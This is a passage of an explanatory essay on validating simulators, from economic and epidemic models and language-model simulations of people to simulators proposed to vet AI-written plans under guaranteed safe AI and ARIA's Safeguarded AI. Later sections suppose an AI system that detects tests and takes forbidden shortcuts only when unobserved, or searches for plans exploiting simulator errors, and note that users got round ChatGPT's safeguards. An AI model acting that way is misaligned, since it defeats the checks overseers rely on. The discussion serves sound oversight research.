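Economists ran into a related problem with the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, θ is a set of parameters fitted to past data, and ε stands for random shocks. To compare policies, economists changed x and left F and θ as they were. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that F and θ summarise people's decisions. People decide partly on what they expect to happen, and a new policy changes what they expect. The parameters therefore shift when the policy does.

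An example with invented figures, using the theory of spending that Lucas used, shows the size of the problem. Households spend 90 per cent of their permanent income, the steady income they expect over the long run. In the past, some changes in their income lasted and others did not. Households could not tell which was which, so they treated a third of any rise as permanent. An economist who studies their records will correctly find that they spend $30 of every extra $100 in the first year. The government then announces a payment:

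| Policy, announced in advance | Rise in permanent income | Actual extra spending in the first year | Forecast from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 every year from now on | $100 | $90 | $30 |
| $100 once | $5 | $4.50 | $30 |

The $5 assumes that a household can earn about $5 a year by saving a one-time $100. The model fits all the past data, but its forecast is too low by a factor of three for one policy and too high by a factor of almost seven for the other.

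Lucas did a similar calculation for a real policy, a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The best estimates of its effect treated each credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects the credit to lapse hurries to buy. Let p be the chance that a credit in force this year continues next year, and q the chance that an absent credit appears next year. The true effect of switching the credit on, divided by the standard estimate, is

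[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a credit that is usually absent for five years and then lasts for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) has 4.5 times the estimated effect. Lucas expected a somewhat smaller ratio if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

Robert Lucas accepted that econometric models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. The validation domain of such a model includes the policy in force when economists collected the data. Learned simulators have a gap for actions nobody recorded, but a change of policy can also alter the effects of actions that were recorded. A $100 payment may appear thousands of times in the records and still have a different effect under a new policy, because people expect something different to follow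 it.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Keynesians tried to measure the effect of changes in policy and doubted that the critique explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas thought that economists could predict the effects of stable rules that everyone understands well, but not those of novel, one-off measures.

### An epidemic model with 940 inputs

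CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who meet at home, work, school and university. Its forecasts, published as "Report 9", contributed to the British government's shift in March 2020 from a policy of herd immunity to one of suppressing the virus.

In 2021 a group of Dutch, British and Polish researchers measured how uncertain those forecasts were. The code had 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to Covid, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers examined 60 and narrowed these down to 19. They gave each a uniform distribution over a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

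Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the reduction in contacts from social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolated themselves. The last two describe how people and the authorities respond rather than the virus itself.

The range of forecasts became much wider. In the first scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. The standard deviation of the inputs averaged about 20 per cent of their values, and that of the predicted deaths about 61 per cent. In the second scenario, which assumed a more infectious virus and later restrictions, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs,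 the program reached that total in less than 200 days.

Even these ranges did not include Britain's recorded deaths. Simulated deaths were clearly too low in the first scenario and closer in the second, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. The group concluded that varying the inputs was not enough, because the scenario and the model's structure were also uncertain.

The Imperial team mainly argued that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It had not claimed that predictions from its settings would match later deaths. A model can get the number of deaths wrong and still rank these options correctly, but the uncertainty study did not test the ranking.

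Fitting a model to recorded deaths is not enough either. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found that several sets of assumptions all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but gave very different numbers of infected and immune people. A government deciding whether to lift restrictions needs to know how many people are immune, and the data do not determine that number.

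### Language models in place of people

CovidSim is an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals and adds up the results. Researchers have built such models of society since the 1970s, often choosing the individuals' rules by intuition. They can now replace these rules with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They tell it whom to imitate and ask what that person would do.

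*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 such characters in a simulated town for two simulated days, then asked each whether it had heard about a Valentine's Day party. The share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17 to 74 per cent. There was no real town for comparison, so people judged whether the characters' behaviour was believable.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, supplied the missing comparison data by simulating real people. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the population, and an AI interviewer talked to each for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, took the same personality test,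 and took part in the same economic games and experiments.

Because people do not always give the same answer twice, the participants repeated everything two weeks later. They matched their own earlier survey answers 81.25 per cent of the time, and the simulations matched those answers 68.85 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have matched 27 per cent. Normalised accuracy is the simulations' rate divided by the participants' own rate, 0.85, and is easily misread as the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations that received only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

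In the experiments, four of the five effects appeared among the participants, and the same four appeared in the simulations. The correlation between the sizes of the real and simulated effects was 0.98, but it falls to 0.75 without one study whose effect was more than ten times larger than any other. The simulated effects were too large in every study, in one case nine times too large.

### Where the simulated people differ from real ones

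Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and measured these distortions directly. The new version compares simulations that know only a person's demographic details with simulations that have both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions:

| Measure | Demographic details only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
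|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to a question, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The simulated population is too uniform, and its opinions follow party lines too neatly. Richer information roughly halves these errors. The exaggerated effects can lead researchers to recruit too few people, because the sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who planned an experiment around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

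A simulation can predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the population. If 20 per cent of people hold a minority view and every simulated person gives the majority answer, the simulation is right about 80 per cent of individuals but puts the minority's share at zero.

The simulations did worst on the economic games, which participants played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed a participant's choice by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the group's average for everyone (0.28). The interviews did not help. Participants who repeated the games missed their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players staying too close to the choice that earns the most money. This is a serious weakness for judging policies, since taxes, fines and subsidies work by changing what people gain or lose.

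*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a cheaper approach without the interviews, using a specialised model to predict how groups answer surveys. On the kinds of survey it was trained on, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model using demographic data. A model that predicted no differences would have scored 50 per cent.

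The gain in the actual percentages is smaller. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 per cent of respondents would have to change their answers for the simulated results to match the real ones, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model and 5.6 per cent for using the national result. On new questions, the specialised model did worse than two general-purpose language models, with an error of 4.7 per cent against 3.7 and 3.3.

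### How researchers check simulated societies

In all these tests, the simulated people answered separately. Markets, rumours and wars depend on how people affect each other, and the evidence that language models can simulate this is much weaker. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. In 22, the only main form of validation was subjective, such as asking people whether the behaviour looked human or pointing out a resemblance to a known social pattern. Fifteen studies used no other kind of validation. Some researchers had one language model judge the realism of another.

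None of the 35 studies carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most drew their conclusions from a single run, although the same language model can give different answers each time. The CovidSim group, by comparison, ran its program 6,000 times. One reason for the difference is that language models take far more computing than simple rules. The review's search ended in March 2025, but researchers were still raising the complaint in 2026, in a paper titled *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

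Studies that do use real data often compare the wrong thing. For example, researchers simulate a social media platform to learn how a new algorithm would affect its users, then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the answer depends on when and how users react to each other, and hardly at all on the style of their posts. One study that did measure reactions found that simulated users were more likely than real ones to go along with the majority.

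Even a close match may be worthless if the language model's training data included the answer. In the published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models have been trained on the scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from a simulation may come from papers that describe it. Engineers would call this validating on the calibration data. In one of the 35 studies, agents played countries in historical wars, and the researchers compared their alliances with the real ones, which appear in any language model's training data. The researchers disguised the countries and tested what happened when they revealed the names. Few other studies seem to have taken this sensible precaution.

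### What simulated people are good for

At present, such simulations are most useful for suggesting possibilities to check with real people. Suppose the bay's team lowers the power limit to 55 W and asks a few hundred simulated customers how they would respond. Some might say they would put two bays in one cabinet to make up for the lost power. Each bay would then warm the other's air, an effect the team's model leaves out. The team can ask its real customers whether they would do this, and a false alarm wastes only a few phone calls. If no simulated customer mentions a problem, the team has learned little, because simulated answers vary less than real ones and are likely to miss unusual reactions.

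Simulations can also narrow a list of options. A health department with ten drafts of a letter could use simulated readers to pick three for a proper trial. But the differences between drafts have to be fairly large. In the one experiment where Park and colleagues' participants showed no significant effect, several kinds of simulation showed a significant effect, and the direction differed among them.

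The evidence does not support using these simulations to estimate how many people will obey a rule, how large an effect will be, how people will behave when their own money is at stake, or what a small subgroup will do. Park and colleagues list subgroups and small effects among the limits of their tests, and all their data come from Americans interviewed in English. In NASA's matrix, the simulation's influence on a decision should stay minor, and the decision should rest mainly on other evidence.

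Proponents reply that the alternatives are also poor. A government has to act without being able to rerun history, and its other options may be an expert's guess or an older model with made-up rules. Simulated people can at least be tested against real ones, and the tests are improving. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on their participants' own answers, the smaller model closed a median of 69 per cent of the distortion gap, compared with 53.5 per cent for the best prompted simulation. Larooij and Törnberg accept that the field is young, but think that agents that understand stories and institutions could let researchers study questions that older models could not address.

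Language models also offer a partial answer to Lucas's critique. A modeller can give them a description of a new policy, including whether it is permanent, so the simulated response does not depend on a coefficient fitted under the old policy. This removes the mechanical error in the $100 example, but it does not show that people would respond the same way, and the economic games suggest they may not.

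Better language models do not automatically produce better simulations. With interviews alone, the simulations matched 68.85 per cent of survey answers in 2024 and 69.4 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5, though the scoring changed slightly. Most of the later improvement came from adding survey answers. Park and colleagues also found that, when given only demographic details, the older GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers less than the new model did. A team that validates a simulation with one model version therefore has to validate it again with the next.

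A blind test like the one for wind turbines would be a stronger reply. Researchers would publish their simulated response to a new tax or rule before it took effect, with an error range, and then compare it with what people did. The result would not exist when the simulation was run, so no language model could have been trained on it.

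## Whether a simulator of an AI plan's consequences could meet the standards

AI systems can now write plans themselves, such as a change to a company's software or a procedure for a laboratory robot. One proposal for keeping those plans safe is to simulate them before anyone carries them out. A simulator would predict each plan's consequences, and people would approve or reject the plan on that basis. They may have no other way to judge a plan that is too long or too technical for them to follow, so they would depend on the simulator more than the bay's engineers depend on theirs.

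### A proof about a model

The most ambitious form of this proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

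Suppose an AI system controls the bay's power and proposes running it at 55 W. The world model is the bay's equation, with any thermal resistance up to 1.32 °C per watt, which is about what the team's most cautious estimate implies. The specification is that the bay stays below 100 °C. The verifier does not need to sample cases, because the temperature rises with the resistance and the highest resistance therefore gives the worst case. That is 22 + 55 × 1.32 = 94.6 °C, so the plan passes. A plan to run the bay at 60 W would fail, because its worst case is about 101 °C.

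Suppose the customer puts the bay in the cabinet whose closed door raises the resistance to 1.49. At 55 W the bay then reaches 104 °C. The proof is still correct, because it concerned a model in which the resistance never exceeds 1.32, but someone else still has to validate that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because they think tests alone cannot justify high confidence. They cite ChatGPT, which testers evaluated for several months before its release, and whose safety precautions users got around within a day. Another of their examples is a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. They note that this conclusion may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The conclusion is generous even without such a change, because a car that fails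 once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering the distance without a failure. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports the case for theory, but engineers can also check their theory against a referent by loading a bridge and measuring how far it bends.

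### What the levels of world model measure

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned program that generates models of cause and effect, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
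| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that a formal proof connects to the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. |

Level 5 suits simple requirements, such as a program never outputting more than 100 names, which doesn't depend on the world outside the program. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

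This scale mainly grades how people built and checked the model, whereas NASA's validation levels grade how it compares with measurements. A model at level 3 on this scale has passed an expert audit, which would put it at level 1 on NASA's scale, for conceptual validity. Reaching NASA's level 2 would require measurements of a representative system. Deriving the model from physics does not remove the need for measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

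### The objection that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that no world model could be accurate enough, for example because some systems are chaotic, and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe in the model. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 per cent if ε is 0.001. Raising the bound to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

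The formula is sound, but a team has to estimate ε through validation. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most one in 100,000, the team would need to test about 300,000 steps without an error, under the conditions in which the plan will run.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI system's own model might consist of billions of weights that nobody can audit. An AI system can also succeed without accurate predictions by watching what happens and correcting its course. And causing harm can be much easier than predicting it, since a person can start a forest fire without knowing which houses will burn.

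Their best reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. But some strategies assume more than others. Running the bay at 60 W and reading the thermometer requires fewer assumptions than predicting the temperature at 60 W from a test at 50 W.

People are particularly hard to simulate. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, and suggest listing a set of possible behaviours instead. The verifier has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set. If the bay's customers might or might not use a cabinet, the highest power that passes is (100 − 22) / 1.49, or 52 W, before any allowance for error in the model. If the set also includes customers who cover the vents, perhaps no useful power passes. More plans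 pass with a narrower set, but the guarantee doesn't cover customers whose behaviour is left out.

The specification can be as hard to write as the model. The bay's quantity of interest is a temperature, but there is no agreed quantity for measuring whether a chatbot follows a rule never to give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether advice proves harmful depends on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful would avoid some of these problems but require a reliable way to detect beliefs in a neural network.

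### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of the same ideas. ARIA (2026) wrote in April that Dalrymple had recently handed it over to Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, after directing it for almost three years. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

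The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why it had stopped an £18 million competition to develop the machine-learning part. AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought that many of the necessary capabilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann's revised programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

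The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Under a later call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles and a separate group attacks each verified system. An American military research programme called HACMS is a precedent. Ammann reports that its formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

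These reasons do not include a failure of the mathematics, so the change of direction does not refute guaranteed safe AI. But the programme has moved towards systems that people can model almost exactly, and attacks on the finished product can reveal false assumptions. Earlier projects on physical systems are continuing, including one on medicine supply chains. Ammann writes that the target for models of climate, epidemics and economies may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent model can still be wrong, because consistency only means that it does not contradict itself.

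### Four kinds of plan

How hard it is to validate the simulator depends on what the AI system proposes to do. The table applies NASA's criteria to four kinds of plan. The levels in the last row are judgements about what a careful team could reach.

| | Software change | Laboratory or robot procedure | Change to a market or organisation | New, irreversible, large-scale action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
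| Consequence of a mistake | Usually moderate | Minor to catastrophic | Moderate or significant | Catastrophic |
| Influence of the simulation | Significant | Moderate, because trial runs also count | Minor, if people rely mainly on a pilot | Controlling |
| Criticality | Yellow | Yellow, or red if someone could die | Green or yellow | Red |
| Verification | Check that the copy is faithful | Known solutions for physics codes, weaker checks for learned simulators | Simple cases with known answers, repeated runs | Possible, and perhaps excellent |
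| Referent | The live system | Measured runs on the same equipment | A pilot, or similar past changes | None for the whole action |
| Domain of validation | The software versions and traffic tested | The materials, sizes and temperatures tested | Hard to define, because people adapt | Does not include the action |
| Reachable validation level | 3, sometimes 4 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new way for a shop's website to reserve items for customers. Engineers can test the change on a copy of the website with its code, settings and recent orders. They don't have to write equations, because the copy runs the same programs as the real site. Verification mostly means checking that the copy has the same version of every component and that repeated runs agree.

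The remaining error comes from what the copy leaves out, such as the bank's payment system and heavy traffic. Suppose the change fails once in 100,000 orders, when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. A test with 10,000 orders has about a one-in-ten chance of revealing the fault. A site that takes a million orders a day would have about ten failures daily.

The team can also record what the copy predicted for earlier changes and compare it with what happened when those changes went live. That could justify level 3, or level 4 for a small component whose inputs are easy to list. The consequence is moderate as long as engineers can restore the old version, but greater if the change pays out money or deletes the only copy of some data.

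Suppose a reaction has worked in a 100-millilitre flask and an AI system proposes running it in a 100-litre vessel of the same shape. The vessel produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times as much surface, so each square centimetre must carry away ten times as much heat. If the contents of the flask ran 5 °C hotter than the cooling water, the simplest estimate is that the contents of the vessel would run 50 °C hotter. A check of the ingredients and the cooling water's temperature would find nothing unusual, since only the size has changed.

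Laboratories can repeat experiments, so a referent is usually available. Measurements on similar equipment support level 2, rising to level 3 if they were made on the equipment itself over much of its range. The case is worse for an untested substance, because no earlier run shows whether it is poisonous.

Robot procedures often rely on learned simulators, and here too realistic video is a poor guide to how well a simulator supports planning. Oefinger and colleagues cite a test for legged robots in which the best video simulators scored only 0.341 out of 1 on path planning, although their footage was convincing. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists short simulations and regular correction with real experience among the ways to limit the effects of simulator errors.

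**A change to a market or organisation.** A chain of 20 shops could test an AI system's plan to cut prices by trying it in one shop. If that shop gained 100 customers a day, but 80 of them came from the chain's other shops, a simulator fitted to the pilot would predict 2,000 extra customers a day if every shop cut its prices. The true figure would be 400, because customers who switch between the chain's shops do not add to its total. Competitors that ignored one shop's price cut may also respond to a cut by the whole chain.

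A good pilot supports level 2 for a single shop or department. A new rule for a whole market may have no pilot, which leaves the simulator at level 1. Simulated people do not make up for the missing pilot, because they handle financial incentives badly. The firm can reverse the price cut, though it may not win back customers who resent the higher prices.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new, irreversible, large-scale action, such as releasing an engineered insect that would spread by itself and wipe out a crop pest across a continent. Even if the simulator's code were flawless and its numerical error tiny, the representative system for level 2 would have to be a similar continent where someone had already released such an insect, and no such continent exists if the action is new.

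Smaller tests leave out the most important factors. A laboratory cage has no food web or weather and allows only a few generations of evolution. An island trial would include more of these factors, but if an insect reached the mainland, the release would already have begun. A more detailed simulation could not serve as the referent either until somebody had measured a comparable case.

Ecologists' records of invading species could test the simulator's prediction of how fast the insect spreads. Level 2 requires agreement on at least some important outputs, so a generous assessor might award it if the prediction matched the records. Level 1 is the safer score, because the records would not show what happens to the birds and plants that depend on the pest, or how the engineered trait behaves after a hundred generations.

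The plan has the greatest consequence and the weakest evidence for related reasons. It could be catastrophic partly because it acts on something that exists only once and that nobody can restore, which is also why nobody can test it. The simulation is therefore the only evidence. A good record on smaller plans does not help much, because a simulator that had correctly predicted 1,000 software changes would be in the same position as Crater, the shuttle model that engineers had calibrated on small pieces of debris. NASA's standard would not necessarily stop the plan, because projects set their own minimum scores.

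### How well text simulators predict

Many AI agents work through text, so a simulator for them can work in text too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such simulators, many of which are language models. Given the current state and a proposed action, the simulator predicts the resulting web page, terminal output or user reply. The survey covers simulations of physical, digital and social worlds, and of abstract worlds governed by formal rules, such as logic puzzles.

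Li and colleagues describe a study that trained simulators for five text environments. In the structured ones, such as a text game about household chores, the simulators predicted the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time. If errors were independent and each one made the whole prediction wrong, a simulator this accurate would correctly predict a 10-step plan 90 per cent of the time, a 50-step plan 61 per cent and a 100-step plan 37 per cent. The real figures could be higher, because some errors won't affect the outcome, or lower, because an early error gives every later step a false starting point.

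Most real tasks are also less clearly defined than a game. Li and colleagues point out that a state described in text rarely has only one correct next state. A customer could ask for a refund in many ways, so someone has to judge whether the simulated reply means the same as the real one. Some web page simulators predict only what changes, in ordinary language. In one comparison, this format was competitive for short plans, but its performance declined fastest as plans grew longer.

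The training data can also be far from reality. In one method, a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment, starting from a handful of examples. This method has produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions without access to the real environment. A simulator trained on them mostly learns to reproduce the language model's predictions of what the software will do.

The language model can instead write a program that acts as the simulator. The program is easier to check because engineers can read it, rerun it and test it on cases with known answers. The survey's map of the field lists such simulators for physical, digital and abstract worlds, but none for social ones.

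### Agents that had a perfect simulator

An accurate simulator is not enough if its user does not know how to use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that was an exact copy of their environment, so each agent could try an action in the copy before taking it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake drawn on a grid, finding a location in a realistic 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets.

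Most of the models did worse on average when they had the simulator. Across all the experiments, which also included questions about pictures, performance fell by up to 5 per cent, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and agents misused about 15 per cent of the predictions. The models had plenty of room to improve, since without the simulator GPT-4o succeeded in 40 per cent of the tasks on average and GPT-5 in 47 per cent.

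Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how agents decided when to simulate, how to interpret the result and how to combine it with their own reasoning. Some agents simulated only one possible future, and others overrode an accurate prediction with a confident guess. Larger models in the GPT series used the simulator less often than smaller ones.

GPT-5 and its smaller version, the newest GPT models in the study, were the exceptions to the average decline, and later models may use simulators better. The study also did not test the people or verifier who would judge the predictions in the gatekeeper proposal. But a person who approves a plan after seeing one simulated future makes the same mistake as these agents. The reviewer should also see what happens if nobody acts or if an important assumption is wrong.

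### The AI system as part of the simulation

A plan often leaves decisions for later. A robot that drops a vial has to decide what to do next, so a simulation of its plan also has to predict the robot's own behaviour. The obvious way is to run the AI system inside the simulator, but the system may behave differently there if it recognises the test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot rule out deception, partly because an AI system could detect features that occur only in the test environment.

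Suppose an AI system always follows the rules when it recognises a test, but takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of other runs. If it recognises no tests, 1,000 simulated runs will contain about 20 shortcuts. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, they will contain about 2, giving an estimated rate of 0.2 per cent. If it recognises every test, even a million runs will contain none, so running more simulations does not remove the error. A more realistic simulator would help, as would comparing its results with records of the AI system's real work under supervision.

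Checking a plan is easier than checking the AI system that produced it. If the AI system hands over a fixed list of steps and a simple program carries them out, the AI system cannot behave differently later. The guaranteed safe approach allows for this, because the verifier can check an output without knowing how the AI system produced it. Even with a fixed list, an AI system that searches many plans for one that scores well may find one that exploits an error in the simulator.

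### Asking less of the simulator

A simulator can refuse plans outside its domain of validation. For the shop's website, it could reject any change to a component missing from the copy. It should also limit the length of the plans it accepts, as Oefinger and colleagues require for learned simulators. If a text simulator is right 99 per cent of the time at each step and the reviewers want 90 per cent confidence in the whole plan, it should refuse any plan longer than 10 steps. It would correctly refuse any plan involving the engineered insect. But reviewers in a hurry might still approve some plans it refused.

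Limiting the possible harm can make a prediction unnecessary. If the bay had a switch that cut the power at 95 °C, the team would not need to know the temperature at 60 W. It would only need to show that the switch works, which it could test hundreds of times on a bench. A company can likewise give an AI agent an account that cannot delete records or spend more than £500. Ammann describes a system in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller can take over, so the guarantee covers the monitor and both controllers together. The monitor can also check whether observations still fit the model, and could have detected the effect of the cabinet door.

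Limits of this kind work only for harms that somebody thought of and can interrupt. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The comparison is sensible because doing nothing can also be dangerous, but it requires a second prediction, of what happens if nothing is done, which may be as hard to validate as the first.

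A team can also split a plan into parts and test each one. If a plan has ten steps and each fails at most once in 100 times, the whole plan fails at most 10 times in 100, even if the errors are related. This holds only if each step starts from conditions like those in its tests. With the price cut, for example, every shop could pass its own pilot and the whole chain could still gain far fewer customers than predicted.

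The most reliable option is to use the simulator only to choose the next small trial. Suppose a company with 100,000 customers gives a software change to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and none has a problem. With 95 per cent confidence, the change harms at most about 0.3 per cent of customers, so releasing it to another 5,000 should harm no more than about 15 on average. If none of those has a problem either, the limit falls to 0.05 per cent, and releasing it to another 25,000 should harm no more than about 13 on average. The simulator's influence is then minor, because the company bases each decision to expand mainly on measurements from real customers. If the simulator is wrong, the company runs a poorly chosen trial and a few customers are harmed.

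Testing a plan in stages assumes that the harm appears before the next stage begins and does not depend on how many people have the change. It also assumes that a trial can stay small, which rules out an insect that spreads by itself. For such an insect, it may be better to change the plan than to improve the simulator. If the engineers made the insect sterile, they would have to keep releasing it, which would be slower and more expensive. But the insects would die out when the releases stopped, and ecologists could start with one valley and measure what happened.
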